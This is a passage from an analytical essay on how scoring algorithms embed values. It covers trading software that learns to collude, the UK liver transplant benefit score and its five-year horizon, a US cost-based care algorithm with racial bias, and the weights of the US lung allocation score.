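When there was a lot of random trading, the programs didn't react to each other but still earned too much. A large order loses a lot of money if random traders happen to push the price the same way. The program then gives large orders a low estimate and rarely tries them again, so the estimate stays low even though the loss was bad luck. If the program overrates an order, it repeats the order and the new results correct the estimate. Dou and colleagues call this biased learning "artificial stupidity".

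Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion, which means a secret agreement, when the researchers themselves say there was no agreement or intent. The objection to the word is fair and may matter in court, but the other investors lose money either way.

The simulated market is also simpler than a real one. The traders know exactly what each asset is worth, and learning took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At a thousand rounds a second, that would take between six hours and 19 months, but the true value of a real asset does not become known that often. Hedge funds do train trading software in simulated markets, where they can run many rounds quickly, but a program might still have to learn to coordinate with unfamiliar rivals.

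### Who can require competition

A designer could try to encode fair competition by subtracting a penalty from the software's objective for every cent above the competitive price. Calculating the penalty would require that price, which depends on rivals' costs and is rarely known outside a simulation. If only one firm adopted the penalty, it would give up profits that its rivals kept.

In Dou and colleagues' competitive benchmark, each trader maximizes only its own profit from the current trade. The colluding programs also maximize only their own profit, but over a longer period, so competition is not simply a value missing from their formula. Shortening that period would discourage punishment strategies, but Dou and colleagues found that it has little effect on the collusion that comes from underrating large orders.

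Limiting the data that software can access is more promising where the data is private. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords using confidential data they had supplied. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would stop the software from using rivals' current private data to set rents. Public prices are harder to withhold, and traders need them for legitimate reasons.

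The remaining option is to enforce constraints from outside, which current law does only in part. US brokers with direct access to exchanges must have automatic controls that block erroneous orders, and European firms must test their trading algorithms and be able to shut them off. These rules address malfunctions and disorderly markets more than learned collusion. The EU's AI Act lists credit scoring, but not trading, as high-risk. Dou told Fortune (2025) that financial regulators aim to protect competition and market efficiency as well as stability. But he and his colleagues note that competition law focuses on communication or shared intent, so it largely doesn't cover programs that learn to collude on their own.

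Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's algorithm and test it in a simulated copy of its market. Such a test could easily miss the problem, because high prices in these experiments depended on both programs. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched learning off and paired programs that had trained separately, prices fell most of the way to the competitive level. An authority might therefore approve a program after testing it against an unfamiliar rival. It would need to test the program with the ones it competes against in the market. Separating those programs would bring prices down, but if they kept learning, they could coordinate again within tens of thousands of periods.

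## Liver allocation and care programmes: maximising one quantity

A firm that programs its trading software to maximise profit is measuring what it wants, but a health service that wants to help the patients who need care most, or who would gain most from it, has to find a number that stands in for need or benefit. The UK ranks most adults waiting for a liver by how many days of life a transplant should add. Some US hospitals have chosen patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost.

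### Days of life gained

Before 2018, the local transplant centre had first call on a donated liver in the UK, and usually gave it to its sickest suitable patient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* describes the national system that replaced this arrangement. The agency expected it to add more years of life and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. Whenever a suitable liver becomes available, software calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each patient:

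Score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

Both terms cover only the next five years, or 1,826 days. Suppose that, of every 100 patients like this one, 90 would live at least five years with the liver and ten would die during the operation. On average, the 100 patients would live for 4.5 of the five years. Without a transplant, half would die after one year and half after three, an average of two years. The patient's score is the difference, 2.5 years, or 913 days.

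NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists the 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor that go into the score. They include both people's ages, the patient's blood test results and the size of any tumour. Patients in immediate danger and some other groups have strict priority, and the score ranks most of the adults who come after them.

The British Liver Trust, a charity, explains that the designers chose between three goals. Ranking by need gives the liver to the person who would die soonest without it, and ranking by utility gives it to the person who would live longest with it. Ranking by benefit uses the difference between the two predictions. NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a presentation for hospital staff, shows how each rule performed in a simulation of 2013, with 1,287 patients and 629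 donors:

| Rule | Patients who died or became too ill for a transplant | Total years of life |
|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | **48** | 5,187 |
| Utility | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | **48** | **5,262** |

Ranking by benefit nearly halved the number of patients lost. Ranking by need did equally well on that measure, with a loss of only 75 years of life, or about three weeks per patient. Ranking by utility did badly because livers went to people who could have waited.

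The totals come to about four years per patient. Many recipients live for decades, so the simulation almost certainly counted only about the first five years, as the score does. It could not have shown whether another rule would save more years of life in the long run.

### Thirty-two years counted as two

The five-year limit can reverse the order of two patients. In this invented example, everyone's remaining life is known exactly:

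| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 3 | 1 |
| Years of life with a transplant | 35 | 12 |
| Gain over a lifetime | **32** | 11 |
| Gain within five years | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 1 = **4** |

The 65-year-old gets the liver, although the 30-year-old would gain almost three times as many years. Doubling the limit to ten years would not change this, because the counted gains would then be seven years for the younger patient and nine for the older one. With a 14-year limit, the gains would be equal at 11 years each, and only a longer limit would favour the younger patient.

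PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, attributes the limit to a lack of longer-term data when the scheme began. The designers built their models from patients who joined the list between 2006 and 2012 and recommended the score in 2014, so they could not have followed anyone for 14 years. The groups say the limit underestimates the benefit for younger people, and they want the agency to consider using the data accumulated since.

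A somewhat longer period might change less than they hope. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares people who had a transplant with people who did not, and finds a gain of 4.9 years for those under 30, 6.4 years at ages 30 to 49, 6.3 years at 50 to 69, and 3.7 years for those over 70. These estimates also stop at a fixed point, so they leave out the later decades in which younger recipients would gain more than older ones. The two groups may have differed in other ways too.

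There is a moral case for a short limit. If the score counted every expected year, young patients would repeatedly go ahead of older ones, a complaint older people can also make about quality-adjusted life years. A limit gives the next five years of anyone's life the same value. But if the patient groups are right about its origin, the designers adopted the limit because they lacked data, and nobody had to defend it as a principle.

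### Equally ill, with different scores

In 2024 researchers published a study of how age affects the score, based on 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease whom Edinburgh's transplant unit had assessed since 2002. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. The researchers combined the records with synthetic data and calculated the scores that patients would receive:

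| Median, in days | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | **1,317** |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |

Both groups come close to the maximum of 1,826 days with a transplant, so nearly all of the difference in their scores comes from the prediction that older patients will die sooner without one. A score designed to measure benefit therefore ranks these patients largely by need, which would also explain why the two rules performed so similarly in the designers' simulation.

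The prediction of need is open to doubt. The two age groups had the same median score, 56, on UKELD, the British measure of liver disease severity. The European and American equivalents showed no difference either. Older people may well die sooner than younger people with the same test results, but the researchers warn that biases in the waiting-list data could make the predictions inaccurate.

Patients leave the waiting list when they receive a liver. If hospitals used to give livers to young patients just before they would have died, the records would contain few deaths among the young. A model fitted to those records could then overestimate how long other young patients can safely wait.

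Some older patients with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, could score high enough to expect an offer, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very urgent illness. The American and Eurotransplant systems did not rank patients by age in this way.

The study calculated scores for one unit's patients and did not track real offers. Nationally, livers did move from younger to older patients after 2018, and death rates became more equal across age groups. This is the best defence of the scheme, because a system that aims to prevent deaths on the list should have sent more livers to older patients if they had been more likely to die waiting.

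### Results since 2018

Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, judged that the scheme had met its objectives in its first two years. Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, patients lived longer after joining the list, and survival after a transplant did not worsen. Several of these researchers work for the agency that runs the scheme.

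The longer record is less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* covers the scheme up to September 2025. Before the scheme began, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the figure has varied from year to year between 6% and 12%. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly. The pandemic interrupted the scheme for more than three months in 2020 and closed several centres the following winter, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation is due to the score.

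The same review finds a significant change in the ages of people who received livers from brain-dead donors, the kind the scheme distributes. The median age of adults joining the list stayed between 54 and 56, so a change in who was waiting is unlikely to explain the change in recipients' ages.

Deaths on the list and one-year survival don't measure the harm caused by a short time limit. Suppose a 30-year-old waits two extra years for a liver, is in worse health by the time of the transplant, and dies at 50 instead of 65. Both measures would count this patient as a success.

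The agency updated the formula's statistical estimates in October 2022. In May 2023, after its monitoring committee discussed it, the agency set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero for patients without cancer, although the effect was statistically significant in the data. People therefore still use judgement in setting weights that came from data.

Doctors also retain much discretion. Over the ninety months, about 2,400 of roughly 6,600 liver transplants came from offers to named patients ranked by the score. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped went to regional centres, which chose the recipients themselves.

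### What days alive leave out

Some people need a new liver because their illness makes life miserable, even though it is unlikely to kill them soon. Suppose a patient with constant, severe itching would survive the next five years with or without a transplant. The transplant would score zero if the score counted only survival gained over those five years. If it raised the patient's health score from 0.4 to 0.9 throughout that time, it would add 2.5 quality-adjusted life years.

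The designers dealt with many such patients outside the formula. People with certain conditions, known as variant syndromes, have a separate list, ordered by waiting time. When a liver reaches the stage at which most adults are eligible, the software randomly picks this list 10% of the time and the list ranked by the score 90% of the time. The agency bases the 10% on the share of new patients who have these conditions. The designers therefore didn't have to decide how much itching is as bad as a death, but they still gave a fixed share of livers to people who are less likely to die without one.

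The lottery doesn't help patients on the main list whose quality of life is also very poor. Primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), which scars the bile ducts, often begins in early adulthood and can cause repeated infections. One patient quoted by the seven groups waited more than three years for a transplant and was too ill to work by the second year. The British Liver Trust explains that the score ignores waiting time because research shows that including it does not help to achieve need, utility or benefit, so patients who want a long wait to count are asking for a fourth goal.

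### Plans for a different score

The agency began a formal review of the scheme, which produced a draft report in September 2025. According to *NLOS*, the response from the charity PSC Support, the draft's main recommendations include a score based on need that accounts for quality of life and other clinical factors, and an end to using age as an unadjusted variable. The draft also proposed an appeals process and a tool that would let people calculate scores themselves.

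Switching from benefit to need may matter less than it seems, because the two gave similar results in the simulation. The more important choice is how to measure need. A score based on UKELD alone would rank the two Edinburgh age groups about equally. If older patients do die sooner at the same UKELD, more of them would then die waiting. If the existing model exaggerates the difference, younger patients could get livers sooner with little harm to anyone else. Better estimates of survival without a transplant would help show which is true, but they are hard to get because doctors try to give every patient a transplant.

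In December 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and would move to implementation. Ian Rowe, one of the two people leading that work, was also one of the researchers on the Edinburgh study. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) mentions that the agency's statisticians were examining what effects the recommendations would have. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 kept the existing score, and PSC Support complained that some changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened.

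The agency changed its rules for hearts more quickly. According to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026), children used to rank behind adults for any heart from a donor aged 16 or over, and waited five times as long. After pressure from doctors and families, the agency announced on 2 December 2026 that children would get much higher priority from the following week. Anyone could find the old preference for adults by reading the rule, whereas the preference for older liver patients arises from many statistical estimates combined, and the seven patient groups complain that the weight given to each variable is unclear.

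### Predicted cost as a measure of need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and appointments. Places are limited, so hospitals use software to find suitable patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used product at a large teaching hospital.

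The software used a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider the others in the top 45%.

Cost was a convenient proxy because insurers record it for everyone, and very ill people tend to be expensive to treat. To check whether it measured need, the researchers compared how ill 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients were at the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, a gap of 26%. Medical measurements also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same scores, with more severe diabetes and high blood pressure, for example.

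The software worked as its designers intended. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the score was calibrated for cost. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients' care. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, though they had more emergency visits.

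Spending depends on how easily people can get care as well as on how ill they are. Suppose two patients have the same three illnesses. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year. The other can't take time off work or doesn't trust the local doctors, and costs $7,000. Ranking them by a perfect prediction of cost would put the first patient well ahead, although the second may need the programme more.

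To show the size of the problem, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the people at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation did not bring in sicker white patients from below the threshold, so 46.5% is not an estimate of the correct share.

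### Choosing a different target

The researchers then trained three new models on the same hospital's data. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and another predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The table shows how much of each outcome fell within the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all chronic illnesses | Black patients among those selected |
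|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | **16.5%** | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | **21.5%** | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | **14.8%** | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected. Those patients also accounted for about 40% more of the chronic illness and almost as much of the avoidable cost. Even a hospital that ran the programme only to save money would have little reason to prefer predicting total cost, because the programme can't save money on treatment that patients would need anyway.

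The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer tried a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

The number of chronic illnesses is also only a proxy. An illness enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who rarely see a doctor may look healthier than they are. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap was larger than the study found. The count also gives mild and severe illnesses equal weight unless designers adjust for severity.

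### Errors that accuracy tests miss

More accurate predictions would not have corrected either target. Even with perfect predictions of next year's bills, patients who receive too little care would still have been underrated, and even a perfect five-year prediction would have left out most of what a young liver patient stands to gain. Routine testing was unlikely to expose these faults because it compares a model's predictions with the quantity its designers chose. The hospital software passed such a test on cost, and the simulation used to test the liver score had the same time limit as the score.

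Extra days of life are a reasonable goal for liver allocation, but the designers stopped counting them too soon. The care programme scored patients by their medical costs, which it did not aim to increase or reward, so counting them over a longer period would not have helped. It might have made matters worse, because a patient who gets little care has low costs, a low score and less chance of extra help, which may keep the costs low the following year.

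The errors also affect different people. The time limit disadvantages patients whose gains would come late, and would do so even if everyone had equal access to care. The cost proxy disadvantages people who use less care than they need. Obermeyer and colleagues measured this by race, but the same reasoning applies to people who live far from a hospital or can't afford the fees.

In both cases, it is useful to compare patients with equal scores on something that matters but is missing from the formula. For the care programme, the researchers could do this immediately because the hospital already had records of illness. For livers, the missing quantity is survival many years after a transplant. The earliest recipients in the designers' data had their transplants in 2006, so some of them can now be followed up after twenty years, though treatment has changed since then.

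## Lung allocation in the United States: five goals in one score

The score that ranks patients for donor lungs in the United States combines five goals: saving people who would soon die without a transplant, favouring people who will live longer after one, helping people who are hard to match, improving access for children and past organ donors, and placing lungs efficiently. By contrast, the UK's liver score ranks most patients by one quantity, the days of life that a transplant is expected to add. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the US allocation rules, has used the lung score, called the Composite Allocation Score, since March 2023.

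*Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) traces the five goals to federal law and regulations, which require allocation rules to rank patients by urgency, avoid futile transplants, promote access, address the needs of children and place organs efficiently. The law doesn't specify how much each goal should count, so the designers had to decide that.

### From zones to points

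The previous rules used strict priority. For lungs from adult donors, they sorted patients into 36 groups by distance, age and blood type, and considered medical need only within each group. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patient with a medical score of 90 out of 100 whose hospital is 251 nautical miles (about 290 ordinary miles) from the donor. This patient would rank below somebody with a score of 30 whose hospital is within 250 nautical miles.

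The composite score is a weighted sum without such boundaries. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, publishes a guide to it. For each attribute, a patient gets a rating between 0% and 100%, which the software multiplies by a weight. The weights add up to 100, so each weight is the most points a patient can get for that attribute. HRSA lists these weights for 2026:

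| Goal | Attribute | Weight | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Days the patient should survive in the next year without a transplant | 23.6111 | Rises faster as the days run out |
| Survival | Days the patient should survive in the five years after a transplant | 23.6111 | Days ÷ 1,826 |
| Biology | Blood type | 4.7222 | 100% for O, 45% for B, 6% for A, 0% for AB |
| Biology | Share of donors ruled out by the patient's antibodies | 4.7222 | Rises faster as the share grows |
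| Biology | Share of donors ruled out by the patient's height | 4.7222 | Rises faster as the share grows |
| Access | Under 18 when joining the list | 18.8889 | All or nothing |
| Access | Has donated an organ while alive | 4.7222 | All or nothing |
| Efficiency | Distance between the donor and transplant hospitals | 15.0000 | Falls with distance |

If *d* is the number of days a patient should survive out of the next 365, the urgency rating is:

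Rating = ( 25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1 ) ÷ 24

This gives 76% for a patient with 30 days, 14% for one with 200 and 3% for one with 300. Miller and Alcorn explain that a day's delay takes a quarter of the remaining time from someone who can wait four days, but only 1% from someone who can wait 100. They treat urgency as a matter of fairness, in which the last days count most. The rating for survival after a transplant is a straight line because it is meant to add up days of life, with each day counting equally.

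The ratings for antibodies and height use a similar curve, where *p* is the share of donors the patient can't accept:

Rating = ( 100^*p* − 1 ) ÷ 99

HRSA justifies the curve by the odds of finding a donor, but the curve only partly follows those odds. A patient who can accept 10% of donors gets about 2.5 more points than one who can accept 50%. A patient who can accept 0.1% of donors gets only 0.2 more points than one who can accept 1%, although a match is ten times less likely.

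### One patient's score

One of HRSA's worked examples is a 69-year-old who is 195 cm tall, has blood type B and once donated an organ. The transplant hospital is 260 nautical miles from the donor.

| Attribute | Patient | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 200 days | 13.69% | 3.2324 |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,270 days | 69.55% | 16.4215 |
| Blood type | B | 44.76% | 2.1138 |
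| Antibodies | Rule out 51% of donors | 9.51% | 0.4491 |
| Height | 195 cm | 18.23% | 0.8609 |
| Under 18 when listed | No | 0% | 0 |
| Past donor | Yes | 100% | 4.7222 |
| Distance | 260 nautical miles | 85.93% | 12.8895 |
| **Total** | | | **40.6894** |

Distance contributes four times as many points as urgency here. But every patient within 400 nautical miles gets at least 85% of the distance points, so among those patients distance has little effect on the ranking.

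Another of HRSA's examples is a 16-year-old who is expected to survive 347 of the next 365 days without a transplant. This patient scores 67.6448, about 27 points more than the 69-year-old. The older patient's greater urgency is worth only 3 points, while the younger one gets 19 for age and 9 for being very small and having antibodies against almost every donor.

### The price of a birthday and a flight

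The exchange rates follow from the weights. One more predicted day of life after a transplant adds 23.6111 ÷ 1,826 = 0.01293 points. Dividing any other difference in points by this number converts it into days:

| Difference between two patients | Points | Equivalent days of survival after a transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18 when joining the list | 18.89 | 1,461 |
| Donor hospital 400 nautical miles away instead of 1,000 | 9.00 | 696 |
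| Blood type O instead of AB | 4.72 | 365 |
| Past donor | 4.72 | 365 |
| 30 days to live without a transplant instead of 31 | 0.17 | 13 |
| 300 days to live without a transplant instead of 301 | 0.015 | 1.2 |

The distance rating falls from 85% at 400 nautical miles to 25% at 1,000, a loss of 9 points out of 15. A more distant patient can make up those points by being much sicker. If all else is equal, someone 1,000 nautical miles away who is expected to survive 94 of the next 365 days ties with someone 400 nautical miles away who is expected to survive 300.

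Being under 18 earns a patient as many points as four more years of expected survival after a transplant, which the score counts up to five years. A 17-year-old expected to live one year after a transplant would therefore rank level with an otherwise identical adult expected to live five. Greater urgency can also put an adult ahead, but if the 17-year-old is expected to survive the next year without a transplant, the adult would have to be expected to survive less than about 24 days without one.

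OPTN's lung committee, which includes transplant specialists and recipients, debated this priority in October 2020. According to the minutes (OPTN, 2020), some members doubted it because teenagers tend to do worse after a transplant. Others made the "fair innings" argument that a 14-year-old should go ahead of a 50-year-old, who has already had 50 years of life, even if the 50-year-old would live longer with the lungs. In an informal poll, 13 of 15 members put age ahead of urgency.

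The argument strongly supports favoring a 14-year-old over a 50-year-old, but it gives little reason to favor a 17-year-old over a 19-year-old, a comparison that troubled one member. The rule gives the 17-year-old 18.89 points and the 19-year-old none. A sliding scale would fit the argument better, since people use up their innings gradually, with no jump at 18.

### Comparing goals in pairs

OPTN first looked for weights using an elicitation method called the analytic hierarchy process. People compare goals two at a time and rate how much more important one is than the other, from 1 (equally) to 9 (extremely). If someone considers urgency twice as important as survival and four times as important as efficiency, and survival twice as important as efficiency, the weights are in the ratio 4:2:1, or 57%, 29% and 14%. Real answers are rarely this consistent, so the software finds the weights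 that fit them most closely.

In 2020, 196 people compared six attributes in this way, spending eight minutes on average. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, reports that 44% of them worked at transplant hospitals and 31% were patients or their relatives. The committee did the same exercise. The table shows both sets of weights, the weights OPTN eventually adopted, and an estimate of those implied by the old rules:

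| | Old rules | Committee | Community | Score in 2023 | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 27% | 18% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after a transplant | 3% | 10% | 19% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Biology | 5% | 19% | 18% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Age | 4% | 26% | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Past donor | – | 9% | 11% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Distance or efficiency | **81%** | 9% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

Alcorn gives the committee's weight on biology as 10%, which must be a misprint for 19%. With 10%, the column adds up to only 91%. Alcorn also reports that the committee gave 54% to the goals concerned with equity, which is only possible if biology has 19%.

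The community valued survival after a transplant about as much as urgency, while the committee valued it much less. Within the community, staff of the organisations that recover organs and offer them to hospitals gave efficiency more weight than any other group.

Participants compared efficiency with urgency without knowing how many miles they were trading for how many days, the same weakness as telling a route planner that time is "twice as important" as money. When OPTN's staff worked out the rates, one day less to live on the waiting list offset 47 nautical miles of distance in the committee's answers and 27 in the community's. One committee member found the distance rates unsettling and would have answered differently if the questions had included numbers. The staff had considered asking people to choose between detailed cases, but thought that method worked less well with patients.

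### The preferences in the old rules

Stewart and colleagues estimated what the old rules had valued. Their method, revealed-preference analysis, infers priorities from past choices and usually studies people. Here the choices were 6,466 rankings that the allocation software had produced for adult donors' lungs in 2018, with an average of 402 patients in each. The researchers looked for the weighted sum that came closest to reproducing them:

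Priority = 0.040 × medical score − 0.007 × nautical miles + terms for age and blood type

Dividing 0.040 by 0.007 gives 5.7, so one point of medical score was worth 5.7 nautical miles, and 25 points were worth 143. The formula's rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the real ones, but the formula could still reverse the order of two patients. It would rank a patient 251 nautical miles away with a score of 90 ahead of one 200 nautical miles away with a score of 50, while the old rules ranked them the other way round. Under those rules, distance made no difference within a zone, but a zone boundary outweighed any difference in medical score. The 0.007 is a kind of average of these two effects. Stewart and colleagues warn that the results may not reflect what policymakers intended.

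The 81% for distance comes from comparing a patient at the donor hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, much farther than lungs normally travel. With a maximum of 1,000 nautical miles, the same formula gives distance a share of about 48%. The old rules' 4% for age worked in the opposite direction from the new score, putting older patients ahead of children under 12 for adult donors' lungs.

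Even so, the gap between the old rules and people's stated preferences was too large for the choice of range to explain. Distance had dominated lung allocation, but the community ranked efficiency last.

### From answers to weights

OPTN used the answers as a starting point, then adjusted the weights by simulating their effects, much as the designers of ACAS X tuned their penalties. Miller and Alcorn report that raising the weight on age above 20% would have given children few extra transplants. A weight above 10% on blood type alone risked overcompensating, leaving patients with types A and AB with worse access than those with types O and B.

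The weight for past donors was more of a compromise. In the committee's poll, 10 of the 15 members wanted to remove it. One argued that donating a kidney has nothing to do with needing a lung, and asked why it should count for more than adopting a child. The community had wanted a weight of about 11%, and OPTN settled on 5%.

The designers also changed what the weight on survival measured. Participants had compared urgency with survival in the first year after a transplant. Nearly everyone survives that year, so the measure barely distinguished between patients, and the designers extended it to five years. They kept the equal weighting that the community had favoured, but the 25 points for survival were now spread over 1,826 days instead of 365, so each predicted day after a transplant counted for a fifth as much. Patients differ by more days over five years, which offsets some of this, but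 participants had not been asked to weigh urgency against five-year survival.

### Deaths on the waiting list

Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022), in *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system*, simulated two years of allocation with different weights on efficiency. In these versions, urgency and survival had equal weights:

| | Old rules | 10% efficiency | 15% efficiency | 20% efficiency |
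|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the waiting list | 435 | **260** | 269 | 280 |
| Median distance in nautical miles | **195** | 353 | 283 | 236 |
| Lungs likely to travel by air | 81% | 79% | 73% | **69%** |

Every version of the score prevented at least a third of the deaths. Lungs travelled farther on average, but slightly fewer needed a flight. The old rules treated all hospitals within 250 nautical miles alike, while the score favours those within driving distance and sends other lungs a long way to high-priority patients.

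Giving urgency twice the weight of survival reduced deaths on the waiting list further, to 231 when efficiency had 10% of the total weight. OPTN chose equal weights because they sent more lungs to people likely to live long afterwards, and Miller and Alcorn report that this gave the best combined survival before and after a transplant. The published averages don't clearly support that claim. Deaths on the list and within two years of a transplant total about 1,447 with equal weights and 1,437 with double weight on urgency, a difference well within the variation between simulation runs. Two years is also too short to capture most of the benefit expected from a five-year measure.

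Outcomes on the waiting list have improved since 2023. OR Manager, a trade publication, describes a Columbia University study of 24,368 patients listed since 2015. The share who died or left the list without a transplant fell from 8.4% between November 2017 and March 2023 to 4.1% in the score's first year. Among the most urgent 5% of patients, it fell from 22.2% to 6.5%. Patients listed in that first year had less time to die or leave the list, so the raw percentages exaggerate the improvement. In a comparison designed to account for this, the earlier patients' risk was still about twice as high.

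*Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review, reports that early analyses show more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list. The score may not be the only cause, because hospitals were also using more lungs from donors whose hearts had stopped, and better technology for preserving lungs.

### The correction for blood type O

One prediction, about patients with blood type O, was badly wrong. These patients can accept lungs only from type O donors, whose lungs can go to anyone. The old rules protected type O patients by putting people with the donor's own blood type first within each zone. The score replaced this protection with points, and Valapour and colleagues predicted from simulations that type O patients would get transplants faster than before.

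The transplant rate for type O candidates fell instead. Neeraj Sinha, who works for one of OPTN's member institutions, describes this in a comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. He attributes the fall to the lost protection, whose importance the simulations had underestimated. In September 2023 OPTN raised the points for type O to the full 5, and the rate improved.

HRSA's guide explains the corrected blood type scale. Type O patients are incompatible with half of all donors. On the curve used for antibodies, that would earn a rating of only 9%, so the 5% weight for blood type would add less than half a point to their score. The corrected scale therefore treats type O as the maximum possible disadvantage and rates it 100%.

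### Five more points for distance

The organisations that place lungs should offer them to patients in order of score, but they sometimes skip patients. In October 2025 HRSA's preliminary analysis linked a rise in skipping to the new score. On 20 November OPTN's board voted to raise the weight on efficiency from 10% to 15% and to cut each of the other weights by one-eighteenth. It used an emergency procedure that let it act before consulting the public. HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* confirms the new weights, which took effect in May 2026.

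Lungs survive only a short time outside the body, and offering them to many distant hospitals in turn is slow and complicated. HRSA expects the new distance scale to leave fewer hospitals at the top of each list. OPTN hopes this will shorten journeys and make it easier to follow the list, but accepts that it won't end the practice of skipping patients.

Because the other weights all shrank in proportion, the trade-offs between them did not change. Being under 18 still counts as much as 1,461 days of survival, as it did before the vote. Only distance now counts for more relative to the other goals, and its effect grew by much more than the rise from 10% to 15% suggests. The old distance scales fell steeply between 45 and 90 nautical miles, where teams switch from driving to flying, and then only gently for a long way. Even a patient at the far end of the country could lose at most 10 points.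 The new scale takes away 9 points between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles alone.

In Valapour and colleagues' simulations, raising the weight on efficiency from 10% to 15% added nine deaths over two years and avoided about 290 flights, or one death for every 32 flights avoided. At the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, this implies a value of roughly $450,000 per avoided flight. But the number of deaths varied by more than nine between runs with the same weights. The simulations also used the old distance scales and took the extra points only from urgency and survival, so they did not test the rule that the board adopted.

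### The consultation of 2026

In a February letter, Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other patient groups complained that OPTN had not explained the decision clearly or involved patients. The foundation says that the lung committee unanimously opposed the change, fearing that more of the most urgent patients would die waiting. It also reports that the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation argued that patients with blood type O or many antibodies could lose access because they often need lungs from far away, and that OPTN had not shown that the remedy would work.

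The board took 1.4 points from medical urgency, 1.4 from survival, and 2.2 from age, biology and past donors. Two directors of the lung transplant programme at Tampa General Hospital overstated the change when they wrote that all five points came from urgency. They objected more convincingly that hospitals unwilling to travel far can already set filters to decline distant offers, so a penalty for distance also holds back patients whose hospitals are willing to travel.

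The best argument for the change is that weights have no effect when organisations don't follow the list. If a simpler list makes them stop skipping urgent patients, those patients could gain even though urgency carries fewer points. Whether they do depends on how often organisations skip patients and who loses as a result. One anonymous transplant physician commented that public scrutiny had already brought skipping back down to its pre-2023 level. If so, enforcing the existing rules might have been enough, and there was little reason to treat the matter as an emergency. Sinha also points out that the board waited almost six months to put its emergency measure into effect.

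Sinha suggested taking any extra points for distance out of the 20 given to patients under 18, arguing that no adult could overtake these patients even if they got only 15. But with the other weights restored to their 2023 values, an adult with less than about 55 days to live would rank above an otherwise identical 17-year-old who could survive the year. The proposal would protect urgent adults and patients who are hard to match, but teenagers would lose some priority.

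The consultation closed on 3 July (see Lung Transplant Foundation, *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation*, 2026). Shortly before then, the foundation counted nearly 350 comments sent through its website. The site offered a ready-made letter, so the number is better evidence of organised opposition than of independent judgements. In a comment published by OPTN, Penn's lung transplant programme supported action against skipping the list but considered the evidence for this change insufficient. The board has not announced whether it will make the new weights permanent. If it does not, the emergency measure expires after twelve months, according to Sinha.

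## Kidney exchange, clinical ethics and language models: values learned from people

The designers of the US lung score surveyed people about its goals, then set the final weights themselves. Kidney exchange researchers have calculated weights directly from people's choices between patients. Other researchers have tried to learn the principles of medical ethics from experts' verdicts on individual cases. Language models also pick up priorities from their training, without anybody setting a weight.

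### Swapping donors

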